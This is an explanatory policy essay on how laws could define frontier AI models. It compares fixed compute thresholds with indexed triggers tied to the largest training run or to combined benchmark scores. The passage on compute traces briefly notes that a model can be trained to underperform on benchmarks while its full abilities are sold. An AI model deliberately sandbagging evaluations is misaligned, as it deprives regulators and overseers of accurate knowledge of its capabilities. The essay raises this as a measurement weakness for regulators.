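# Measuring the state of the art for AI rules that follow the frontier

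## What must be known before a rule can follow the frontier

Frontier AI usually means the most advanced artificial intelligence models at a given date. Since 2023, several governments have written, or tried to write, laws that place duties on the developers of these models, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents, while leaving most other developers alone. These laws must distinguish frontier models from ordinary ones, and most do so with a fixed threshold, a number written into the statute. The alternative is an indexed trigger, a legal condition that applies to a model based on its distance from the best models of the day. The threshold then moves with the frontier, just as a pension indexed to consumer prices changes with those prices.

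An indexed trigger depends on a measurement that somebody has to make and keep up to date. A developer can compare its own model with a number in a statute without knowing anything about its competitors, but it can compare its model with the largest in the world only if someone tells it how large that model is.

### Compute, orders of magnitude and benchmarks

Developers train an AI model by running enormous amounts of arithmetic over text, images and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers step by step until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which here is a count. It is easy to confuse with operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Toward a Federal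 Framework*, an otherwise useful comparison of frontier laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, contains this error.

A chip that performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second would take about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months. Operation counts vary so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A count of 10^26 is one order of magnitude above 10^25, and half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2.

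Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is useful to lawmakers because more of it goes with greater ability for a given type of model, and it is fairly easy to define and verify, as Toner and Fist observed in *Regulating the AI Frontier* after a series of expert workshops. Developers also plan their compute before they start training, so they can tell in advance whether a fixed threshold will apply to them. But the link between compute and ability weakens over time, as better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. A rule must also specify which compute counts. California's law counts the initial training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good outputs), as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted.

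The other common yardstick is the benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which testers score models, often by the percentage they get right. A composite index combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores come closer to measuring what lawmakers worry about, which is what a model can do. But testers cannot score a model before it exists, and the result depends partly on the prompts they use and the tools, number of attempts and computing power they allow.

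### The fixed thresholds now in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the Act also compares models with the most advanced ones. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as amended in March 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 all set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. In October 2026, Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* still gave these figures for the EU, California and New York, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed all three state laws as enacted. Most of California's duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

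The United States has no equivalent federal statute. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the House of Representatives, would also use 10^26. It would let an official raise that number, but not lower it, and would require a review at least every two years. California's technology department must reassess the definitions annually and recommend updates, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. These provisions maintain a fixed threshold, so the number stays the same between revisions regardless of what developers build.

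### From a number to a distance

The idea of a regulatory threshold that adjusts automatically goes back at least to 2023. In May of that year, Toby Shevlane and colleagues defined frontier models partly as those "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models". Two months later, in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) discussed how to define frontier AI in law. They called it a "dynamic category" and described three ways to define it, without recommending any of them. The first was a fixed threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP. The second was a compute threshold that declines by formula as new models do better on standard benchmarks, which they likened to the inflation adjustments in American statutes. The third was to regulate only models that exceed the most capable models shown to lack dangerous capabilities.

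The two moving thresholds in that appendix go in opposite directions. The threshold that corrects for better methods falls, because a model can now be equally dangerous with less compute. The threshold set at the best model known to be safe rises as evaluators clear stronger models. Neither is quite a rule about distance from the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which cites the appendix as a precedent, defines such a rule and calls it a "frontier-connected threshold". In its example, a regulator notes the largest model in existence at the start of a three-month period, then places duties on any model trained during that period that exceeds it or comes within one order of magnitude of it. Kumar and Manning were interested in this rule partly for administrative reasons, because they forecast that it would catch a roughly steady number of models each year,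 while a fixed threshold would catch more and more.

In general form, the rule covers a model with training compute C if

C ≥ R(t) / 10^d

Here R(t) is the reference point, the measured value of the frontier at date t, and d is the distance rule, in orders of magnitude. With d = 1, the line is at a tenth of the largest run. With d = 0, the rule covers only the record holder and anything that matches or beats it. Toner and Fist drew the same contrast between a "thin" frontier of literally unprecedented models and a "thicker" one that includes some systems behind the leading edge, which corresponds to a larger d.

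A rule based on test scores naturally uses subtraction, covering a model with score S if S ≥ R(t) − m, where R(t) is now the top score and m is a margin in points. Taking logarithms of the compute formula gives the same form, log C ≥ log R(t) − d.

A rule by rank covers a model if it is among the best k. The reference point is then the score of the kth-best model, and the margin is zero. Ties aside, this rule covers k models no matter how close their scores are, whereas the other two rules cover however many models are within a set distance of the leader.

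### Five invented models

The following example is invented, including the names, and assumes that all five models are on public release.

| Model (invented) | Training compute (FLOP) | Test score | Within one order of magnitude of the largest run | Within five points of the top score | Top three by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5×10^26 | 86 | yes | yes | no |
| B | 3×10^26 | 91 | yes | yes | yes |
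| C | 10^26 | 90 | yes | yes | yes |
| D | 4×10^25 | 89 | no | yes | yes |
| E | 6×10^24 | 70 | no | no | no |

The largest run is A's, so with d = 1 the compute line falls at 5×10^25. A, B and C are above it and D is just below. The top score is B's 91, so a margin of five points puts the score line at 86, which includes A, B, C and D. The top three by score are B, C and D. The three rules therefore select different sets from the same five models on the same day. All of them include B and C and exclude E, so they differ only on A and D. A is a very large model with middling results, and D scored three points higher with less than a tenth of the compute.

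Small changes in the distance matter as well. Moving d from 1 to 1.1 lowers the compute line to just under 4×10^25 and brings D in. Cutting the score margin from five points to four lets A out. (A fixed threshold has edges too. The state laws apply to models above 10^26, so C, sitting exactly on the number, would not count.)

### Four choices behind the reference point

A legislature has to settle four things before anyone can give R(t) a value. One is what to measure, as the five models illustrated. Besides compute and test scores, the workshops that Toner and Fist ran considered how much money or energy development takes and how widely society uses a model. The choice affects when a developer can find out that the law applies. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a definition that developers could apply before training begins. A planned compute figure makes that possible if the developer also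 knows the reference point, but the developer can only guess a future test score.

The line also depends on which models count. Suppose the developer of A has also trained a model with 4×10^27 FLOP and uses it only inside the company. If unreleased models count towards the reference point, the line rises to 4×10^26, and B and C, which were well above the old line, fall below the new one. If instead A is foreign and only domestic models count, B's run is the largest, so the line falls to 3×10^25 and D is included. A model can in principle set the reference point without being subject to the law, so a statute needs to specify separately which models define the frontier and which ones it regulates.

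Published counts already depend on decisions like these. Kumar and Manning forecast only released models, using a database kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that estimates the training compute of notable models. A model qualifies for the database if it meets at least one criterion, such as more than 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million or state-of-the-art performance. They cite an Epoch figure of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. CSIS, also relying on Epoch, reports about 18 for May 2026. The true number is unlikely to have fallen by nearly half in a year of rapid growth, so the two counts probably include different models.

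The date matters because the frontier moves quickly. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the training compute of frontier models over the past decade. At that pace, a reference point three months old is too low by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5, which is tolerable if the distance rule is a factor of ten. A reference point one year old is too low by a factor of four or five, which is most of an order of magnitude. But if the reference point were updated continuously, a developer could begin training under one threshold and finish under another. Holding it constant for a quarter, as Kumar and Manning suggest, is a compromise. The law must also specify whether a model stays covered after the threshold rises above it.

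A rule can compare a model with other models and still not follow the frontier. The version of California's SB 1047 that passed the state Senate in May 2024 covered models above 10^26 FLOP, and also any model with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model "in 2024". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the second provision as an attempt at future-proofing, because it would have covered later models that reached the same ability with less compute. But in the notation above, t is fixed at 2024, so as the frontier advanced, the provision would have covered models further and further behind it. Legislators later removed the provision, and the governor vetoed the bill.

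Regulators must also decide whose compute figures to accept. The developer knows its own compute best but has the most to gain from misreporting it. Toner and Fist warn that strict duties tied to compute would encourage creative bookkeeping, much as the American rule that banks report transactions above $10,000 led people to split large payments into smaller ones. Under an indexed trigger, a wrong figure for the leading model moves the line for everyone, whereas under a fixed threshold it misplaces only that model. If an outside estimate put A's compute at half its true value, B would become the record holder, the line would fall to 3×10^25, and D's developer would acquire legal duties because of a mistake about a competitor.

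Real lists can disagree even more than the invented ones. In May 2026 Sexton named seven models as the frontier: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark, Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. The three models that CSIS found above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch's data for the same month were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. No model appears on both lists. Both lists could be right, because Sexton was naming the state of the art and Epoch was estimating operations. But a regulator who had to publish a value for R(t) that month would have had to choose between them.

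## The case for using the largest training run

The simplest way to give R(t) a value is to use the training compute of the largest completed run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes the fullest case for measuring models by their training compute.

One argument for using the largest training run is that its developer can estimate the compute before training starts. It has a rough idea of its maximum compute three to twelve months ahead, when it plans its data centres. Between a few days and two weeks before the start, it has committed the chips and fixed the model's design, so it can predict the total with high confidence. It knows the exact figure when the run ends, typically two to six months later.

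Compute also leaves traces outside the developer's control, such as chip purchases, electricity use and cloud bills. Regulators have made little use of them so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU and American regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves. A developer could lower its count by using less compute, but that normally makes the model worse. It is easier to fake a low test score, because a developer can train a model to underperform on a benchmark and still sell its full abilities.

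The largest training run also suits an indexed trigger because the regulator needs to find only the maximum. The largest runs take tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies have, so the regulator can start with a short list of data centres. Finding the top test score, by contrast, requires testing every serious contender under the same conditions.

The case for using the largest training run depends on compute being closely related to ability. The evidence for this is strongest for pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger runs reached lower losses (the error in these predictions). *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* describes a natural experiment with test scores.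 Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so its methods had little time to change between them. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and its scores improved by at least as much as the relation between compute and scores in the Llama 3 family predicts.

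Compute works well as a measure when methods stay the same. When methods differ, Erben and colleagues describe compute as weakly correlated with performance averaged over many tasks, and they do not consider it a reliable predictor of performance on any single task.

### Two ways to count operations

The first method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

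Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It usually lies between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another's results. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. If we assume 40% utilisation for 67 days, or 5.8 million seconds, we get

16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.8×10^6 ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

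With the same chips and 67 days, 20% utilisation would give 1.9×10^25 and 60% would give 5.7×10^25. The estimate also depends on the peak speed used. A chip runs about twice as fast each time the developer halves the number of bits used to store each number, so someone who applies the 8-bit speed to a 16-bit run will overestimate the run's compute by a factor of two.

The second method starts from the model. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. Producing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Hence

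training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Llama 3.1 405B, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13 ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation, which accounts for the length of the training texts, gives 4.06×10^25, about 7% more. Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those parameters. Counting all the parameters of a model that uses one in twenty would overstate its compute by a factor of 20.

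Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that the regulator take the geometric mean, which is typically within a factor of 1.18 of each. (In an annex, they write "harmonic mean" instead, but for figures this close the choice changes the answer by about 1%.) If a law allows only one method, they prefer the hardware count, because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design.

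An error of a factor of 1.4 is about 0.15 orders of magnitude, which is small compared with a distance rule of one order of magnitude. It is hard to think of another property of an AI model that two independent methods measure so consistently.

### How many models the rule would cover

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models a regulator would have to handle under such a rule. They fitted the forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database and left out 2024 because Epoch had not yet added all of that year's releases.

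First they project the total compute available for AI, which grows by a median of 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of the 6.3 times a year in the historical data and the 3.4 times in a separate forecast, with the forecast weighted three times as heavily. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divide that compute among models of different sizes using a pattern in past data. If M is the size of the largest model of the year, models of size m or smaller take up about (m/M)^k of the year's training compute, with k between 0.9 and 1.1. For k = 1, this puts 90% of the compute into models within one order of magnitude of the largest. The largest model takes a random share between 5% and 50%. Finally they draw models at random from each size band until the compute runs out, and repeat the simulation 1,000 times.

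The table gives the median forecasts of new models per year, with 90% intervals in brackets. The forecasts assume the rule from the previous section, in which the regulator resets the reference point every three months.

| Distance from the largest run | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 orders of magnitude | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| Within 1 order | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
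| Within 1.5 orders | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

The medians barely change, which is the rule's main advantage for administrators. But the intervals are wide, so an agency that hired enough staff for 15 models in 2028 might have to deal with 7 or 35.

The count stays steady mostly because of the assumptions. Let T be the year's training compute and s the share that goes to the largest run. Models within one order of magnitude of that run take about 0.9T, and a typical model in this band has a size of about sT/√10. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly 2.8/s models. T cancels out, so growth in compute doesn't affect the count. The count depends on s, which Kumar and Manning draw from the same distribution in every forecast year. At the middle of that distribution, about 16%, the formula gives 18 models, close to their medians. The rule would cover fewer models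 if one company pulled far ahead of the others, which would raise s, and more if many companies reached the same scale.

Their own figures for 2024 illustrate this. The median number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest run is 31 for 2024 and 14 for 2025, because for 2024 they fixed the largest run at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-4o, instead of drawing it at random. That run was only about a tenth of the year's training compute, and the formula gives 28 models for s = 0.1. GPT-4o was also not the largest model to date. The same database lists Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2023, at 5×10^25 FLOP. A statute would have to specify whether it means the largest run of the year or the largest ever.

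A plain measurement error has a milder effect. If a regulator underestimated the largest run by half, the line would drop by 0.3 orders of magnitude, and using the 2026 medians, the rule would cover about 19 models instead of 15.

Kumar and Manning checked their method by running it for 2020 to 2023, and all twelve observed counts (three distances in each of four years) fell within the 90% intervals. This is only limited support for the method, because the intervals could be wide (5 to 34 for models within one order of magnitude in 2021) and the data they had fitted included those four years. For that distance, the simulation's median was 9 models in both 2021 and 2022, but the observed counts were 19 and 16. The observed count rose from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021, then fell to 16 and 11, so an agency using this distance would have seen its workload nearly triple in a year.

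Fixed thresholds look worse in the long run. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103–306) and 81 above 10^26 (45–148). These are running totals, whereas the table counts only new models each year, so comparing them directly exaggerates the difference. Subtracting successive medians gives about 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. The number still rises each year, but in 2026 the two kinds of rule would cover about the same number of new models.

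So far the forecast looks high. The median forecast was 7 models above 10^26 by the end of 2025 and 24 by the end of 2026, yet CSIS found only three in Epoch's data for May 2026. Some of the gap may come from developers who publish too little for Epoch to make an estimate, and some from developers who found they did not need runs that large.

### The proposals for the European Union

Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommended raising the EU's fixed line from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and discussed two ways to make it move. One would put the line an order of magnitude below the largest known training run. Based on Kumar and Manning's medians, that would capture about that many models each year. The other would tie the line to the overall trend in frontier training compute.

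No single figure moves the trend much, not even an unusually large run or a wrong estimate of one. But if developers stopped scaling up, a line that followed the old trend would keep rising until it was above every existing model.

They suggest that the regulator review the threshold twice a year, looking at how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training methods have become. Frontier compute roughly doubles every six months, so a threshold meant to last until the next review should allow for that growth. The regulator could also publish non-binding forecasts of later thresholds to help developers whose training runs span a review.

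Erben and colleagues have limited enthusiasm for an automatic link, because developers would find it harder to plan and the leading companies could time or skew their disclosures to move the threshold. For example, a company with one enormous model and several medium-sized ones would benefit from a generous count of the enormous model's training compute, because a higher reference point could release the others from regulation. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, with compute as its main tool.

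They also describe two developments that could make the whole approach fail. Developers might keep reusing old base models and improve them with further training that takes little compute, so that ability rose while compute hardly changed. Or better algorithms might raise ability faster than compute grows. In 2025 they saw no sign of the first and considered the second the more pressing problem.

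### What counts as training

Both developments make it matter which operations are counted. Erben and colleagues propose counting every operation that directly updates the final model's parameters, plus any that produces training material dependent on the model's current state. The second part is important for reinforcement learning.

Their example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4×10^13 operations of search, and learning from the move took about 10^11, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. Language models trained by reinforcement learning also generate their own training data, and the formula of six operations per parameter per token leaves out the compute this takes. The hardware count includes it, provided the developer runs everything on its own chips.

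Post-training, which is everything after pre-training, used to take a negligible share of compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one common form of it took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Llama 3.1 405B. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, post-training took about 20% of the total. To spare developers paperwork, the study proposes letting them leave out minor operations that together come to less than 20%, and DeepSeek-R1's post-training was already at about that limit.

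Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, is harder to account for. It involves three computations: training the model that writes the text, running that model, and training the new model on the result. Erben and colleagues would count only the last if the text is reusable, reasoning that it is then a dataset like any other. They acknowledge that this fits badly with the AI Act, whose recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The computation used to generate the text would be hard to measure in any case, since a developer may generate a hundred answers and keep one.

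Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The study would count the operations the teacher performs during the small model's training, but not those used to train the teacher. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 5×10^26 FLOP, never releases it, and distils it into a product that takes 2×10^25 FLOP to train. The product counts as a 2×10^25 FLOP model, though much of its ability comes from a run 25 times larger. If the law also excludes unreleased models, the larger run doesn't count towards the reference point either.

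The choice is starker for combined models. If a developer joins ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model, the total could be counted as 10^26 or 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, which gives 10^25, though they admit that a developer could exploit this to hide operations. The two totals differ by an order of magnitude, the same distance that most of these proposals use in their rules.

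The count also leaves out failed and exploratory runs because they do not update the final model. That is defensible for comparing models, but most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

### When a better model takes less compute

Epoch estimated that GPT-5, the flagship model OpenAI released in 2025, took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that earlier generations of GPT had each been about a hundred times larger than the last, and that on this pattern GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

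Epoch AI's article on the compute behind GPT-5 attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on post-training, where additional compute produced more improvement. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary. It also noted that the comparison covers only the final training runs. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

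An indexed trigger set one order of magnitude below GPT-4.5's training compute would still have covered GPT-5, unless GPT-5 used less than a tenth as much compute. The rule can work even if the largest run does not produce the best model, as long as the best model's training compute is not too far below that of the largest run.

More recent evidence puts that condition in doubt. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with much less, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and expected it to accelerate as AI systems take over more of the research.

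The low figures already account for reinforcement learning. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that they include post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov observed that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* relays outsiders' guess of about 10^27 for Mythos but notes that reliable estimates are lacking. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a calculation that 200,000 H100 chips running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation for three months would reach 1.3×10^27.

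If 10^27 is the right figure for the largest run, a threshold one order of magnitude lower would be 10^26. Most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below it, including some that were at the frontier when they were released. This is a much worse result than the GPT-5 case, because the rule would miss some of the models it is meant to cover.

Setting the threshold far enough below the largest training run to catch efficient frontier models would also catch many ordinary ones, and the reason for preferring an indexed trigger was to keep the list of covered models short and steady. A threshold two orders of magnitude below the largest run would be 10^25 FLOPs, the same as the fixed threshold that Anthropic has recommended for large developers since June 2026. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration,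 objected that a threshold about 100 times below the leading models could impose costs on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

One company's figures are not enough to show how general the problem is. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but it cannot see their data. If every developer became more efficient at the same rate, the reference point would fall along with the other models and the rule would still work. The rule fails when efficiency differs a lot between developers, because a more efficient company may then have the best model without having the largest training run.

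Some gains in ability involve no training. A reasoning model often does better when it works on a problem for longer before answering, though this takes more computation each time someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of this inference-time computation, finds that every existing regime sets its threshold on training compute and that none attaches a duty to inference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training compute as a good example of a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning and inference have both become more important. Erben and colleagues reply that the users of a model decide how much inference to pay for, so it falls outside a rule aimed at developers. This reply is not very convincing for reasoning models, because their developers train them to think at length and choose which settings to sell.

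Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that if pre-training at enormous scale stopped being the way to build the best models, more companies could reach the frontier by more varied routes, and regulators could no longer identify the frontier by watching a few firms with huge data centres. At the time, leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of training text.

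Pre-training has continued to improve models since then. In December 2026 Anthropic published the pre-training losses of its models back to 2023, including three it had not released. The newest, from November, had a much lower loss than its predecessors and was clearly more capable than the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But a lower loss can come from better methods or data as well as from more operations, so these results are stronger evidence for pre-training as a source of progress than for counting FLOP.

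Two weeks earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's pre-training losses and proposed that the leading developers agree on a common cap. An indexed trigger could likewise use the lowest pre-training loss, rather than the most compute, as its reference point. Loss is also a single number, and unlike compute, it reflects improvements in algorithms. However, a fair comparison would require every developer to measure loss on the same text, and pre-training loss would not capture what a model gains from later reinforcement learning.

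Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, has argued that compute is an increasingly unpredictable guide to a model's ability. Erben and colleagues reply that the AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk. The threshold therefore only has to cover the largest training runs, and officials can add unusually capable small models individually. To do that, they need some evidence of a model's abilities other than the amount of compute used to train it.

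## The case for using capability test scores

The EU's AI Act already defines its frontier by capability. It places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Exceeding the 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. Supporters of test scores want regulators to apply the definition directly, by testing models and setting the threshold from the results.

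A score reflects improvements from any source, so a rule based on scores would cover a capable model however little compute its training took. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, point out that a model's ability depends heavily on the quality of its training data, which a count of operations doesn't measure. They add that developers usually run the standard benchmarks anyway, so testing would add little cost. Their study, from the same Joint Research Centre collection as the compute study by Erben and colleagues, details how a regulator could turn scores into a legal threshold.

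### Turning four scores into one

Their worked example uses four public benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has exam questions on many subjects, with ten possible answers each. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 has mathematics problems from the hardest of five levels, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. For real use, they would add parts of two benchmarks in which a model works through longer engineering jobs with software tools.

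They ran the four benchmarks on 33 models and combined the results by principal component analysis. With only two benchmarks, each model would be a dot on a graph, with its mathematics score on the horizontal axis and its science score on the vertical axis. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so the dots would form a long, sloping cloud. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction summarises both scores in one number, called the first principal component. With four benchmarks the cloud has four dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

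Benchmarks on which scores vary a lot would dominate the result, so Hobbhahn and colleagues first put all four on a common footing. If x is a model's score on a benchmark, m the average of all the models' scores on it, s their spread and p the weight that the analysis gives that benchmark, then

combined score = sum over the benchmarks of p × (x − m) / s

A model with average results on everything gets zero. Multiplying out gives the published formula, in which P, G, L and H are the model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, written as fractions:

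combined score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because scores on it vary least. After the adjustment for spread, the four benchmarks count almost equally, each with 23% to 26% of the weight.

For Mistral Large, a French model in its November 2024 version, the calculation is

2.60×0.697 + 3.27×0.419 + 2.30×0.556 + 1.98×0.866 − 5.25 ≈ 0.93

The table in the study's annex gives 0.942, because the published multipliers are rounded. Some of its other rows are below.

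| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.107 |
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.792 |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.942 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.694 | 0.444 | 0.377 | 0.811 | 0.493 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.658 |

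The example takes GPT-4o as its reference model, which puts the line at 0.99 and leaves Mistral Large just outside. Three or four more correct answers among the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have brought it in. (With the rounded multipliers, GPT-4o itself scores only 0.98 and misses its own line, so a regulation would have to print more decimal places.)

The combined score captures 69% of the variation between the models' results. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a plain average of the four scores as a simpler version, and they expect it to lose very little. On their data, the average puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o as the combined score does.

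### Who picks the reference model

The formula ranks models, but it does not set how far down the ranking the frontier extends. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that to the enforcement authority, which would choose a reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds. They call their own choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and suggest that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic.

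The choice of reference model greatly changes how many of the 33 models the rule covers, from 2 with o1-preview to 9 with GPT-4o and 14 with Claude 3 Opus. The study's advice on updating the line has the same gap. Under that advice, the regulator would place the line between the weakest model that counts as "most advanced" and the strongest one that does not, so somebody must already have sorted the models into those two groups.

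A legislature could avoid this by fixing the distance from the top model instead. GPT-4o is about 2.1 units below o3-mini, the top model in the table, so a statute could cover every model within 2.1 units of the leader, and the threshold would move with the leader. But the unit depends on the averages and spreads of the models and benchmarks in the table, which change whenever the regulator updates it. If the next table contained models with more similar results, the same gap in test performance would come out as more units, so the statute would also need to fix the scale.

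Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks, the line and the testing instructions every six months, with help from an expert group, and dropping saturated benchmarks. A reference point set at the top score would usually be out of date before the next revision. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the organization's capability index for about a year after March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months.

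### Screening and robustness

Testing every model on every benchmark would be wasteful, so the proposal has three stages. Models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro are exempt. The rest are tested on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with illustrative cut-offs of 40% and 45%, and only those that pass go on to the remaining benchmarks and the combined score. In the annex data, the first stage exempts 19 of the 33 models. If failing either second-stage test is enough for exemption, 11 models remain, including all nine at or above the GPT-4o line. The other 22 would then skip the final stage, which has the most expensive tests, and the full calculation would not have covered any of them.

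One of the 19 exemptions is clearly wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was among the strongest openly available models of early 2025, but it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer, so it scored 50% on MMLU-Pro and came third from the bottom overall. The annex also lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the table as a proof of concept with known failures, and filled in a few missing entries statistically. In a working system, such errors would affect every model, because the averages, spreads and weights all come from the same table.

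They tested robustness by altering the data and checking how much the ranking changed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, equals 1 if no two models swap places and −1 if every pair does. Adding random errors of about 2.5 percentage points to the scores gave a tau of 0.966, which means 9 of the 528 pairs swapped. Errors of 5 points gave 0.913. Leaving out any one benchmark gave between 0.91 and 0.93, and leaving out two gave between 0.80 and 0.88. They conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes.

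That is a fair conclusion about the ranking as a whole, but a legal line matters most for models near it. Errors of 2.5 points in each of the four benchmarks, a size Hobbhahn and colleagues consider large, produce an error of about 0.13 in the combined score. Mistral Large was only 0.05 below the line, so errors of that size would put it above the line about a third of the time.

Their broader argument for robustness is that model rankings carry over from one benchmark to another, so the exact choice of benchmarks matters little. But the study they cite for this compared image classifiers.

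### A common scale for models that took different tests

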